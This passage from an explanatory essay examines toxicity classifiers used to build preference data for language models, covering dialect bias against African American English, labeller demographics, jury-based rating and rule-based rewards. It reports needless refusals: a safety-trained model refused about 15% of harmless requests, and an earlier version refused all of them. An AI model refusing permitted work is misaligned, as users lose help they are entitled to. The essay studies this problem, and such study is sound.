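To isolate the labelling step, Sap and colleagues had paid crowd workers rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw the dialect that software had inferred, and a third saw the tweet with its author's likely race. Five workers from each group rated each tweet.

| Ratings of AAE tweets | Tweet only | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
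|---|---|---|---|
| Could offend someone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to me | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Because all three sets of workers read the same tweets, the words alone can't explain the differences. All of the drops are statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. Perspective's labellers saw comments without any information about who wrote them, so they were most like the workers in the "tweet only" column.

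Besides naming a dialect, the instructions told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and that the suffix "-ass" is harmless in AAE. Some workers may have just followed the hint. Sap and colleagues add that about three-quarters of the workers were white and that some may have been trying not to seem prejudiced. The experiment is good evidence that labels depend on what labellers know and what they read in the instructions, but weaker evidence about which labels are right.

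### Who the labellers are

The make-up of the labelling pool can also decide a label. Take an invented comment that 60% of one group of people and 20% of another would call toxic. If a share $w$ of the labellers comes from the first group, the expected fraction who call it toxic is

$$t = 0.6\,w + 0.2\,(1-w)$$

With $w=0.8$ this gives 0.52, so a majority vote from a large pool will label the comment toxic. With $w=0.5$ it gives 0.40, so the vote will label the same comment harmless. Hiring more labellers in the same proportions only makes the estimate of 0.52 more precise.

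*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured how far ratings vary with raters' beliefs. In the first study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in AAE and five contained swearwords, with no overlap. The participants also filled in questionnaires about their attitudes, including a scale of racist beliefs that measures resentment of minorities and denial of racial inequality.

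The higher people scored on racist beliefs, the less offensive they found the anti-Black posts, with a correlation of −0.51. Squared, that means about 26% of the variation between people's ratings goes along with their racist beliefs. People who scored higher on racist beliefs also rated the posts as less racist (−0.57). Conservatives found the posts less offensive than liberals did (−0.37), while people who thought hate speech does serious harm found them more offensive (0.45).

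The pattern for AAE posts was in the opposite direction and far weaker. People who scored higher on racist beliefs rated these posts as slightly more racist, with a correlation of 0.089, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. None of the attitudes was significantly linked to how offensive people found the posts. White and Black participants also didn't differ significantly, though the researchers had expected them to.

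In the second study, which was closer to ordinary labelling work, 173 people rated 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post. The AAE posts could contain swearwords and reclaimed slurs, which the targeted group now uses among its own members without hostility. This time, conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did, and the difference was largest for posts with a reclaimed form of the n-word. The link between racist beliefs and finding AAE offensive was not quite statistically significant.

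It would therefore be an exaggeration to say that prejudiced labellers are the main reason classifiers mark down AAE. These studies give much stronger evidence that some labellers let anti-Black posts pass. Several of these posts were politely worded, such as one that asked where white history month was. If a classifier learned from lenient labellers, a response like that could easily be labelled "chosen".

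*Annotators with Attitudes* also compared the participants' ratings with Perspective's scores. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who scored low (0.17). A difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. On AAE posts, the scores were closer to women's racism ratings than to men's, and closer to the ratings of people who believe in one correct form of English than to those of people who don't. They were also slightly closer to white participants' ratings than to Black participants', though that difference could easily be chance. The researchers call this a pilot study, and the differences by racist beliefs and by participants' race need a larger test.

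### Dialect gaps in newer tests

Most of this evidence is from classifiers trained before 2020, so the obvious question is whether later ones do better. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested Perspective and two versions of Detoxify. They include a few pairs of sentences with matching content:

| Sentence | Perspective | Detoxify | Detoxify "unbiased" |
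|---|---|---|---|
| I can't forget you | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Cant fuhgit you | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| You're white | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| You're black | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

In the library example, the scores of the chosen and rejected responses differed by only 0.01, so a spelling that shifts a score by 0.2 would be enough to determine which one ranked higher.

The researchers also scored 500 tweets, half of them in AAE, and counted expressions from a dictionary of Black American speech. The top fifth of Perspective scores began at 0.25 for tweets without any such expression and at about 0.55 for tweets with at least one. Leaving out texts with swearwords made no significant difference. The gap was smaller in YouTube film reviews and spoken interviews, and it was negligible when Detoxify scored the YouTube reviews.

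This is moderate evidence at best, because the dictionary detects AAE poorly. It found 1.5 expressions per AAE tweet and 1.0 per mainstream tweet, and slightly more per interview with white speakers from Ohio than with Black speakers. The classifiers were therefore reacting only partly to dialect.

In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert, an openly available classifier trained on data from a Jigsaw competition, on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard American English. The AAE tweets averaged 0.28 for toxicity and the others 0.15. This is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests, because the tweets were about different things, software had assigned the dialects, and Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 were harmless. A single pair of sentences from the same paper is in some ways more convincing. "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" scored 0.68, and the same sentence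 with "Muslim" in place of "Christian" scored 0.90.

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested emotion classifiers, which are closely related to toxicity classifiers, and checked their output against labels for the same texts. One classifier wrongly detected an emotion 25% of the time when a text had few features of African American English (AAE) and 60% of the time when it had many. On AAE texts, the best classifiers wrongly predicted anger and disgust more often, and joy less often. A toxicity classifier could plausibly make the same mistake, but the study didn't test one.

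*Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, cites earlier work showing that Perspective also flags too much speech from LGBTQIA+ communities and too many replies that argue against hate. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a study in which the accounts of many prominent drag queens scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults as a sign of closeness, and a classifier that scores one tweet at a time can't distinguish these from real insults.

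Newer guard models still have trouble telling harmful text from harmless text that looks similar. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, two of them current guard models, on pairs of similar-looking texts in which one was harmful and the other wasn't. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine of the eleven languages, but not in Arabic or in Hindi written in Latin letters. The test didn't include AAE, so it doesn't directly measure the dialect gap in guard models.

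### Whether the gaps reflect real differences

Defenders of the scores can reply that a gap in average scores doesn't prove bias, because one set of tweets may really be more toxic than the other, and a good classifier should then score it higher. Sap and colleagues assumed in their 2019 study that the average tweet is equally toxic in either dialect, and they say that checking this would take a deep understanding of social norms about profanity. Davidson and colleagues concede that they can't rule out real differences between their two sets of tweets, because nobody had labelled those tweets for abuse.

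They did make a partial check by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. The reclaimed form of the n-word appeared fifteen times as often in the AAE users' tweets. Among tweets that contained it, the ratio for "offensive" fell from 2.7 to 1.2 and the ratio for "abusive" from 2.2 to 1.3. One classifier labelled these tweets hate speech slightly less often when an AAE user had written them. So differences in vocabulary explain much of the original gap, but not all. Among tweets that contained a sexist insult that people also use casually, one classifier still predicted hate speech 2.7 times as often for AAE users.

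Perspective's scores follow a similar pattern. Their correlation with AAE was between 0.31 and 0.45 in the two collections of tweets that Sap and colleagues studied, but only about 0.06 in a random sample of general tweets. The stronger correlations seem to come largely from how researchers picked tweets for those collections. But the low correlation in the random sample doesn't rule out a heavy penalty on each AAE tweet, because AAE tweets are a small minority of all tweets, and a rare feature can't explain much of the overall variation in scores.

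Comparing sentences with matched content avoids the problem of unequal toxicity, since "Cant fuhgit you" is clearly no ruder than "I can't forget you". Sabadin and colleagues point to results from HateCheck, a public set of test sentences in which the same slur or swearword appears in both hateful and harmless uses. Two trained models and two commercial services classified only 18% to 40% of the harmless uses of reclaimed slurs correctly, yet they handled harmless swearing such as "That's a great fucking idea" almost perfectly. Presumably the training data had plenty of friendly swearing and very few friendly slurs. Sampling bias of this kind would produce such a gap, which is hard to attribute to a real difference in toxicity. Such tests show that the error exists, but not how often it occurs in everyday text, because researchers wrote or picked the sentences.

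Under Jigsaw's definition, a high score for "I saw his ass yesterday" is a correct prediction if the sentence would put off most readers of some website. Critics would say that those readers' reaction is itself the bias, and no measurement can settle that disagreement. For someone training a language model, it may not matter who is right, because a score that accurately predicts one audience's reactions can still be a bad guide to what the model should say to another.

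### How well debiasing works

The other reply is that developers can fix a biased classifier and keep the method. The passages Dixon and colleagues added removed 29% of the unevenness without reducing quality. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict from the classifier's internal features whether a text is in AAE. The classifier learns to predict the toxicity label while making the second network fail. They report substantially fewer false positives on AAE text, with minimal loss of performance in detecting hate speech.

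Sap and colleagues' experiment suggests that people judge tweets in African American English (AAE) more leniently, and perhaps more fairly, when they know the dialect. Adversarial training hides this information from the classifier. That can stop the classifier from penalising a tweet just for being in AAE, but it also makes it harder for the classifier to learn that a word can be friendly in AAE and hostile elsewhere.

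Training on more text in the dialect avoids that problem. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* reports that this training made an emotion model fairer on texts with many AAE features, without causing major errors on other texts.

Detoxify's "unbiased" version can lower scores unevenly. In Resende and colleagues' examples, it scored "Cant fuhgit you" lower than the other version did, but still at 0.53. It cut the score of "You're white" from 0.88 to 0.25 but that of "You're black" only from 0.97 to 0.89, so the gap between the two grew from about 0.1 to more than 0.6. Four sentences are far too few to judge a classifier by, but they do show that a developer shouldn't rely on the name "unbiased".

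Sabadin and colleagues warn that lowering a classifier's sensitivity, the crudest fix, has a drawback. A classifier that flags less AAE text overall also misses more of the real abuse in it, which often targets the dialect's own speakers. A flat correction for dialect has the same drawback when scores are used for ranking, because it lowers the scores of insults as well as pleasantries.

These repairs all work better against sampling bias than against annotator bias. A developer can find harmless sentences with the word "gay" in any encyclopedia, but a skewed label looks like any other, and the usual accuracy tests count a classifier as correct when it agrees with that label. Correcting the label requires relabelling by people who know the dialect, or at least know that they are reading it. Some researchers would also keep the labellers' disagreements instead of averaging them. Someone who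 downloads a finished classifier gets one trained on the old labels.

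## The case for changing who or what does the judging

A toxicity classifier's score depends on somebody's judgement but doesn't show whose. Developers who don't trust the labels behind the classifier can also stop relying on a single score. They can keep each rating attached to the person who gave it and decide whose ratings count, or they can write down what counts as toxic and have a language model apply that policy to each response.

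### What an average can hide

In another invented example, 80 people from group A and 20 from group B read two replies to the news that a library will close on Sundays. The table shows the share of each group that calls each reply toxic.

| Reply | Group A | Group B | All 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some neighbourhoods never read anyway. | 10% | 70% | 22% |
| They closing it on my one damn day off. | 30% | 20% | 28% |

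Group A likes the second reply less, perhaps because of the swearword. Group B finds the first one far worse because it insults the neighbourhoods where group B lives. A classifier that predicted the overall shares perfectly would score the insult at 0.22 and the complaint at 0.28, so extreme-pair selection would make the insult the chosen response. A majority vote would lose even more information, because neither reply reaches 50%. Both would be labelled "harmless", and the data would no longer show that the groups disagreed.

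The order changes only if group A makes up less than about 71% of the raters, however many people the developer hires.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) criticizes preference training in general for aiming at people's average preferences and so smoothing over legitimate differences between groups. The paper adds that developers could combine feedback in ways that preserve disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three forms this might take in a language model. The model could present the range of reasonable answers, take on a particular perspective when asked, or give each answer as often as a given population would.

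### Filling the seats of a jury

The best-known method for toxicity is *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022). The developer chooses what kinds of people should sit on a jury, usually of twelve, for instance six women and six men. A model then predicts how individual annotators of those kinds would rate a new text.

The training data were 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 annotators also gave their gender, race, politics and other details. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two annotators of the same comment disagreed 36% of the time.

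The model works somewhat like a film recommender. It combines the text of the comment, the groups an annotator belongs to, and what it has learned from that annotator's other ratings. Group membership helps when someone has rated few comments, and the person's own ratings show where they depart from the group. To reach a verdict on a text $x$, the system draws 100 juries at random that fit the developer's specification, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages:

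$$V(x)=\operatorname*{median}_{j=1,\dots,100}\Big(\frac{1}{12}\sum_{i\in J_j}\hat r_i(x)\Big)$$

Here $J_j$ is the $j$-th jury and $\hat r_i(x)$ is the predicted rating of juror $i$. Taking the median keeps a few unusual juries from deciding the result.

On comments outside its training data, the jury model's predictions differed from an individual's rating by 0.61 points on average. An ordinary classifier, which predicts one rating for everybody, had an average error of 0.90. The classifier's error was 1.12 points for Black annotators and 0.87 for white annotators, compared with 0.65 and 0.60 for the jury model. This is good evidence that a single score fits some groups worse than others. The jury model was also better at predicting the average rating of ten actual annotators, with an error of 0.27 against the classifier's 0.41.

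Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries, and could analyse 16 of the results. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many seats for people who weren't white as juries matching the dataset's make-up would have had, and 31.5 times as many for non-binary people. Ten of the 16 moderators said they had favoured groups that the sample comments targeted. Their juries reversed the ordinary classifier's decision on about 14% of comments. Annotators had disagreed more often about those comments (46% of the time) than about the rest (37%).

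The system can also search for the smallest change of seats that would reverse a verdict. In the library example, a jury with ten members of group A and two of group B would prefer the insult, as the full pool of raters does. Giving two of group A's seats to group B would reverse that verdict. A developer who sees that the choice depends on two seats might well drop the preference pair.

The researchers tested their method on comments and did not train a language model with it. A developer could rank candidate responses by a jury's verdict, but the evidence so far is only about how well the method predicts people's ratings.

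### A hundred raters per conversation

With only five ratings per comment, it's hard to tell a group's shared view from one person's mood. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more ratings per text, on far fewer texts, all of them conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. In one part of the dataset, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations. In the other, 173 people in the US and India rated 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings.

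The raters answered detailed questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, so DICES covers much more than toxicity. In the smaller part of the dataset, a rating counts as "unsafe" if the rater answered "yes" to any question. About a third of the ratings there were unsafe and just over 60% were safe. Many of the conversations were harmless banter. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models predict people's answers, includes a DICES example in which the chatbot only tells the user that they don't have to talk to it.

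Every conversation in the smaller part also has a label from a safety expert, and the expert disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of the conversations, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and the reverse was true in 4%. A developer who replaces experts with a diverse crowd shouldn't assume that the crowd will be stricter.

DICES also shows how hard it is to measure a group's shared view. Latino raters agreed with each other the most by one measure, and white raters did by two others. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for careless work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They concede they can't fully separate sincere disagreement from error.

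### Models trained on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether all this makes a difference to a trained language model. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany and gave each five chatbot responses to prompts about gender. A model without safety training had written the responses, sometimes after being told, for example, to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy.

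Participants rated each response for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, with about three raters per response. Raters of the same response gave different answers in 85% of cases. The five qualities also overlapped in ways that a single score would hide. For example, participants found 21% of the responses they considered emotionally aware to be toxic as well.

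Men gave lower toxicity ratings than women. The 18% difference reported in the paper's abstract is a difference in odds. If a woman had a 50% chance of giving a response a higher toxicity rating, a comparable man would have about a 45% chance. Race, politics and country made no significant difference to toxicity ratings. Because the prompts were about gender, that result is weak evidence about how the same people would rate anti-Black posts or tweets in AAE. Black participants did rate the responses as more emotionally aware than white participants did, and conservatives rated them higher on this than liberals did.

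The team then used DPO to train seven models, ranging from 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from one group at a time. Each group in a comparison contributed the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the results. Two human experts checked 50 of its grades and agreed with about 85%.

| Groups compared | Quality trained and tested | Difference after training |
|---|---|---|
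| Women and men | Toxicity | 0.035 lower with women's ratings |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings |
| White and Black participants | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher with white participants' ratings |

All three differences are statistically significant, but they are small on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. Only the comparison between women and men used toxicity ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how models trained separately on Black and white participants' toxicity ratings would differ.

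The other two comparisons are harder to interpret because GPT-4o-mini grades emotional awareness by its own standard. A higher grade for the model trained on white participants' ratings may mean that the model is more emotionally aware, or only that GPT-4o-mini's standard is closer to those participants' standard.

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of dealing with disagreement:

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity |
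|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each response | 0.229 |
| The majority's answer | 0.158 |
| One rater's answer, picked at random | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and the researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Part of the advantage may come from having more training examples, since about three people rated each response. But the extra examples can't explain all of it, because averaging also leaves one rating per response and did almost as well. The result weakens the case against averaging and supports Wulczyn and colleagues' finding that fractions make better labels than majority votes. However, the test measured only the overall drop in toxicity, so a model could do well on it and still rank responses against a minority's consistent view.

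Other choices mattered at least as much as who gave the ratings. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point answers and by 0.198 when those answers were reduced to two options. When the team trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159. The alternative, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a response for beating the average of several responses to the same prompt, lowered it by 0.020.

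### Objections to choosing the raters

Somebody still has to choose which groups sit on the jury. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could leave out a relevant group, and that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. A platform could also blame an unpopular decision on its jury. They recommend that organisations publish the make-up of their juries and let the people affected challenge it. This would make the choice visible, but it wouldn't settle who should judge, for example, a joke that one minority tells about itself and another finds offensive.

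A more practical problem is that human ratings take time and money. The median rater in the smaller part of DICES spent two minutes on a conversation. At that rate, the 123 raters spent about 1,400 hours in total rating all 350 conversations. Ali and colleagues paid their participants about $6,000 in total, or $1.10 each time someone rated a response on all five qualities. At the same price, three ratings for each of Wehner and Fritz's 50,000 responses would cost about $165,000, though asking only about toxicity would be cheaper. A jury model avoids most of this time and expense by predicting the ratings. But it can only include jurors like the people in its data, and some of the moderators asked for more jurors with a particular combination of identities than the dataset contained. It also needs personal details, such as annotators' sexual orientation, that could leak.

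The strongest objection is that demographic groups predict individual ratings poorly. When Gordon and colleagues gave their model only an annotator's group memberships, its average error fell from 0.90 to 0.81. Adding learned information about the individual reduced the error to 0.61, so group membership alone accounted for less than a third of the improvement. In Ali and colleagues' data, people in the same group also agreed only weakly about toxicity, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44.

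People's beliefs may be more informative about how they rate toxicity than their demographic group is, as *Annotators with Attitudes* also suggested. Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, predicted individual toxicity ratings from people's earlier ratings, demographics and survey answers. Replacing the real demographics with guesses based on the survey answers worked about as well, so the demographics probably added little beyond the survey answers.

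Defenders of juries can reply that their model predicts individuals' ratings and uses groups only to choose the jurors. That reply is fair when the dataset already contains ratings by those individuals, but it is less convincing for new people. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) cites an experiment in which models given information about each annotator did no better on unseen annotators than a model that used only the text.

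### Rewards built from written rules

In the second alternative, developers write down which responses they want, and a language-model judge checks each response against that text. This replaces asking raters what they find toxic. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI describe such a system in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*.

"Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety" reports that human labellers fill gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. For example, when ranking answers to people who talked about self-harm, some labellers preferred answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to someone in another country. Correcting such a preference means labelling the data again.

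Mu and colleagues also found that language models are better at answering narrow questions than at applying a long policy all at once. So they split the policy into short statements that are either true or false of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". They then classed combinations of these statements as ideal, less good or unacceptable for each kind of request. For example, a judgmental refusal of a criminal request ranks below a polite refusal but above compliance.

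For each statement, the judge gives the probability that it is true. A weighted sum of these probabilities is added to the ordinary reward:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

As before, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, though this reward model learned only from ratings of helpfulness. $\phi_i$ is mostly the judge's probability for statement $i$, though a few of the terms combine several statements, and $w_i$ is its weight. To set the weights, the researchers generated four responses of differing quality to each of about 6,700 prompts and minimized

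$$\max\big(0,\;1+R(x,y_r)-R(x,y_c)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the response that the rules rank higher and $y_r$ the one they rank lower. The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least 1. Suppose two refusals both have an ordinary reward of 2, and "contains judgmental language" has a weight of −1.5. If the judge gives that statement a probability of 0.1 for one refusal and 0.9 for the other, the totals are 1.85 and 0.65, and the loss is zero.

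The total then serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to improve the judge's instructions.

They compared three large models. Researchers on the team, who couldn't see which model had written a response, graded the answers to 353 prompts:

| Training | Free of disallowed content | No needless refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
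| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training on the human safety ratings produced the safest model, but it refused about 15% of harmless requests. An earlier version had refused every harmless request in the team's tests, because the labellers' data contained too few examples of needless refusals ranked low. A rule can penalise needless refusals directly.

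The method needs a capable judge. The largest judge was right on about 94% of the human-labelled responses, but the smallest on only 44%, and training with smaller judges produced models that refused more. Replacing Detoxify with a capable judge would therefore use up much of the computing power that Detoxify saves. Mu and colleagues also expect rules to work less well where quality is hard to define, as in essay writing.

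Someone still has to decide whose values a written policy should reflect. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already agreed on the policy, and they don't study how that agreement is reached. Ali and colleagues object that fixed principles bypass human disagreement and may enforce a narrow set of values. But outsiders can at least read a written policy and argue with it, which they can't do with the opinions of anonymous labellers.

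### Quoting a slur and using one

A written policy should have its clearest advantage over a classifier when the same word is harmful in one sentence and harmless in another. Under Mu and colleagues' example policy, the model should refuse requests for hateful content but help with translating, summarising, classifying or explaining it. One of the permitted examples is a sentence about the history of an anti-gay slur.

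A developer could apply the same distinction to candidate responses by asking the judge about each use of the word separately. The statements in this table are invented:

| Statement for the judge | Dictionary note | Insult to a stranger | Joke between friends in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the slur | True | True | True |
| Discusses the word or quotes someone else | True | False | False |
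| Uses the word to demean someone | False | True | False |

If the rule marks a response down only when the third statement is true, the dictionary note keeps its full reward. A classifier has to combine all three facts into one number.

The third column is the difficult one because the words alone may not show whether the speaker belongs to the group or whether the two people are friends. A judge can use that information only if the developer supplies it. Someone can also quote an insult in order to repeat it. The policy can mention such cases, but the judge still has to recognise them. The 94% accuracy of Mu and colleagues' best judge is an average over many statements, most of them easier to judge than this one. In Sabadin and colleagues' tests, guard models usually did worse than a native speaker at distinctions of this kind.

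### Whether judges treat dialects alike

A language-model judge also learned from human text, and Mu and colleagues warn that moving the judgement from people to a model can magnify the model's biases. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) tested language-model judges on 60 varieties of ten languages or language groups. They started with English statements that people had rated for toxicity and used translation software and dialect rules to produce the other versions. For one variety, a Bengali speaker from Dhaka said the sentences in their own words. Three fairly small models then rated every version from 1 to 5 using a written rubric.

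The headline result is reassuring. The researchers define dialect consistency as

$$C=1-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|A_{\text{standard}}-A_i\big|$$

where $A_{\text{standard}}$ is the share of ratings in the standard variety that match the human ratings, and $A_i$ is the same share for the $i$-th of $m$ dialects. The average was 96%. The weakest model fell to 88% in Finnish and 86% in Latvian, but all three scored at least 96% in English.

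This measure can hide a lot of inconsistency, because it compares how often the judge is right, not whether it gives the same statement the same rating. A judge that was right about one half of the statements in standard English and the other half in a dialect would have rated every statement differently in the two, yet its consistency would be 100%. Something like this could have happened here, because the models matched the human ratings only 49% of the time, even after the researchers had grouped the ratings into broader bands. The human ratings were also of the English originals, so the test assumes that translation doesn't change how toxic a sentence is.

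Most of the dialect text was also artificial. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites evidence that AAE produced by rules or a language model understates the effect of the real dialect. The paper tested six models on real tweets, and after a passage in AAE, all six generally preferred to continue in standard English.

Newer models still show this bias when they rate people. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models, and 18 of them rated speakers of AAE as more toxic than speakers of standard English. The average difference was 0.091. All 19 models also rated AAE speakers as angrier and less professional, and 16 rated them as less intelligent.

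A developer who tests a language-model judge only with sentences that name a group, such as "You're black" and "You're white", could miss a bias against dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier research in which language models made more positive statements about African Americans when the text named the group, but associated African American English with negative traits when the text didn't name the group. The gap was largest in models trained with human feedback.

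One remedy that is easy to try is telling the judge about the dialect in its policy, as Sap and colleagues did with their human labellers, but this may not be enough. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, prompting shifted the models' preference for standard English less than directly adjusting their internal activations did. That experiment measured how models continue a text, not how they rate toxicity, so a developer would still need to test the instruction on real AAE, comparing the judge's ratings sentence by sentence.

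## What the score measures and what it misses

Even a classifier trained on perfectly fair labels would measure only toxicity. Anyone who uses it to choose between responses assumes that the lower-scoring one is less harmful. That assumption fails in ordinary cases, because the classifier makes a mistake or because something other than toxicity matters more.

### Four answers to one question

This example and its toxicity scores are invented. A user writes, "My boss told me to mix bleach and ammonia to clean the toilets, and called me an idiot when I refused. Was he right?" The mixture gives off poisonous gas. A model produces four responses.

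| | Response | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| A | He may well have a point. They work nicely together, so do give it a try. | 0.02 |
| B | No, and he's a damn fool. That mixture makes poisonous gas. Never do it. | 0.74 |
| C | No, the mixture makes poisonous gas. "You're an idiot" is also an insult, and you can report it. | 0.46 |
| D | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. | 0.03 |

Extreme-pair selection makes A the chosen response and B the rejected one. The pair trains a model to prefer A's advice, which could put someone in hospital, over B's correct warning. Requiring a minimum gap between the scores doesn't help, because these two are 0.72 apart. Without A, the refusal would be the chosen response.

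Most people who know about the gas would probably rank C first, then B, D and A. The scores match that ranking on only one of the six pairs of responses, C over B.

Yet arguably only C's score is wrong, because C quotes an insult to explain it. A is polite, so its low score is correct, and B does contain an insult. With a better toxicity classifier, C's score would be lower, but A would still be preferred to B.

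### The definition and the labelling instructions

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the labelling instructions required only one of these conditions, so a comment could count as toxic just for being rude.

Response B is rude about the boss, but a user whom the boss has just insulted is unlikely to leave the conversation because of it. B is therefore toxic under the instructions but not under the definition, and a classifier learns from labels that follow the instructions.

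The claim that toxic comments make people leave is in doubt. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. They also cite Saveski and colleagues, who found that toxic conversations on Twitter tended to have larger and deeper trees of replies. Readers can react differently to the same insult, with some leaving and others staying. It's also unclear what "leave a discussion" means for someone who asks a chatbot a single question.

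Researchers have nevertheless used the score as a stand-in for hate speech, political incivility and the safety of language models. Gervais, Dye and Chin tested one of these uses by comparing Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human judgements of incivility. They summed up the agreement with the F1 measure:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged tweets that are uncivil, and recall, the share of uncivil tweets that get flagged. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective's best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. A tool would get that score if it found a third of the uncivil tweets and two-thirds of its flags were wrong. Some of the error probably comes from the difference between incivility and toxicity, so the result doesn't show that Perspective is equally bad at scoring toxicity. It does show how badly a score can perform when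 someone uses it for a related concept, and "harmful" is further from "toxic" than "uncivil" is.

### What a score of 0.8 means

According to the Perspective documentation quoted earlier, a score of 0.8 means that eight out of ten people would consider the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject this interpretation, citing a 2017 release note in which Jigsaw says it normalised the scores against a dataset with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments. In real collections, toxic comments make up far less than half of the total.

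Suppose that a score $s$ is an accurate probability on the evenly split dataset. If the share of toxic texts in a real collection is $\pi$, and its texts are otherwise similar, the probability that a text with this score is toxic becomes

$$p=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)(1-s)}$$

A score of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of 0.26 when $\pi=0.08$, the toxic share of Civil Comments, and 0.035 when $\pi=0.009$, the share of attacks in Wulczyn and colleagues' random sample from Wikipedia.

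This correction preserves the ranking of responses, because $p$ always rises with $s$, but it affects rules about the gap between two scores. A rule that requires a gap of 0.3 treats scores of 0.5 and 0.8 the same as scores of 0.02 and 0.32. At 8%, the first gap corresponds to 18 percentage points of probability and the second to only 4.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) takes a more favourable view of the scores, treating them as calibrated probabilities. When people rated an ordinary language model's output, they were more likely to call a text toxic if it had a higher score. The score therefore tracks human judgement, though nobody should read it as the share of people who would call a text toxic.

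### Missing context and missing text

The classifier scores each text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or what came before. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of a message like "don't tell your mum about our chats". An older brother might send it to a child about a surprise present, and so might an adult who is grooming the child, so no classifier can distinguish the two cases using only the words.

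The prompt is the most important context for a model's response. "Yes, that's fine" is harmless after a question about parking but dangerous after one about mixing bleach and ammonia. A developer can score the prompt and response together, but then a rude prompt may raise the score even when the response is polite.

The classifier also can't be relied on to account for why a rude word is used. According to Detoxify's documentation, which Hartmann and colleagues quote, the classifier scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". That would count against both B and C in the example.

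Perspective can also miss toxicity in long texts. Talas and Hutchings found that it scored only the first 501 characters of each text, or a little over 80 English words, a limit that its documentation doesn't mention. Most reader comments fit, but a chatbot's answer may run to 400 words, so four-fifths of it would go unscored. If such an answer turned abusive only in its last paragraph, the abuse wouldn't affect its score.

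Scoring a long answer in pieces and keeping the highest score avoids this, but it penalises longer answers. If each harmless piece has a 2% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, an answer with five such pieces has a nearly 10% chance of at least one.

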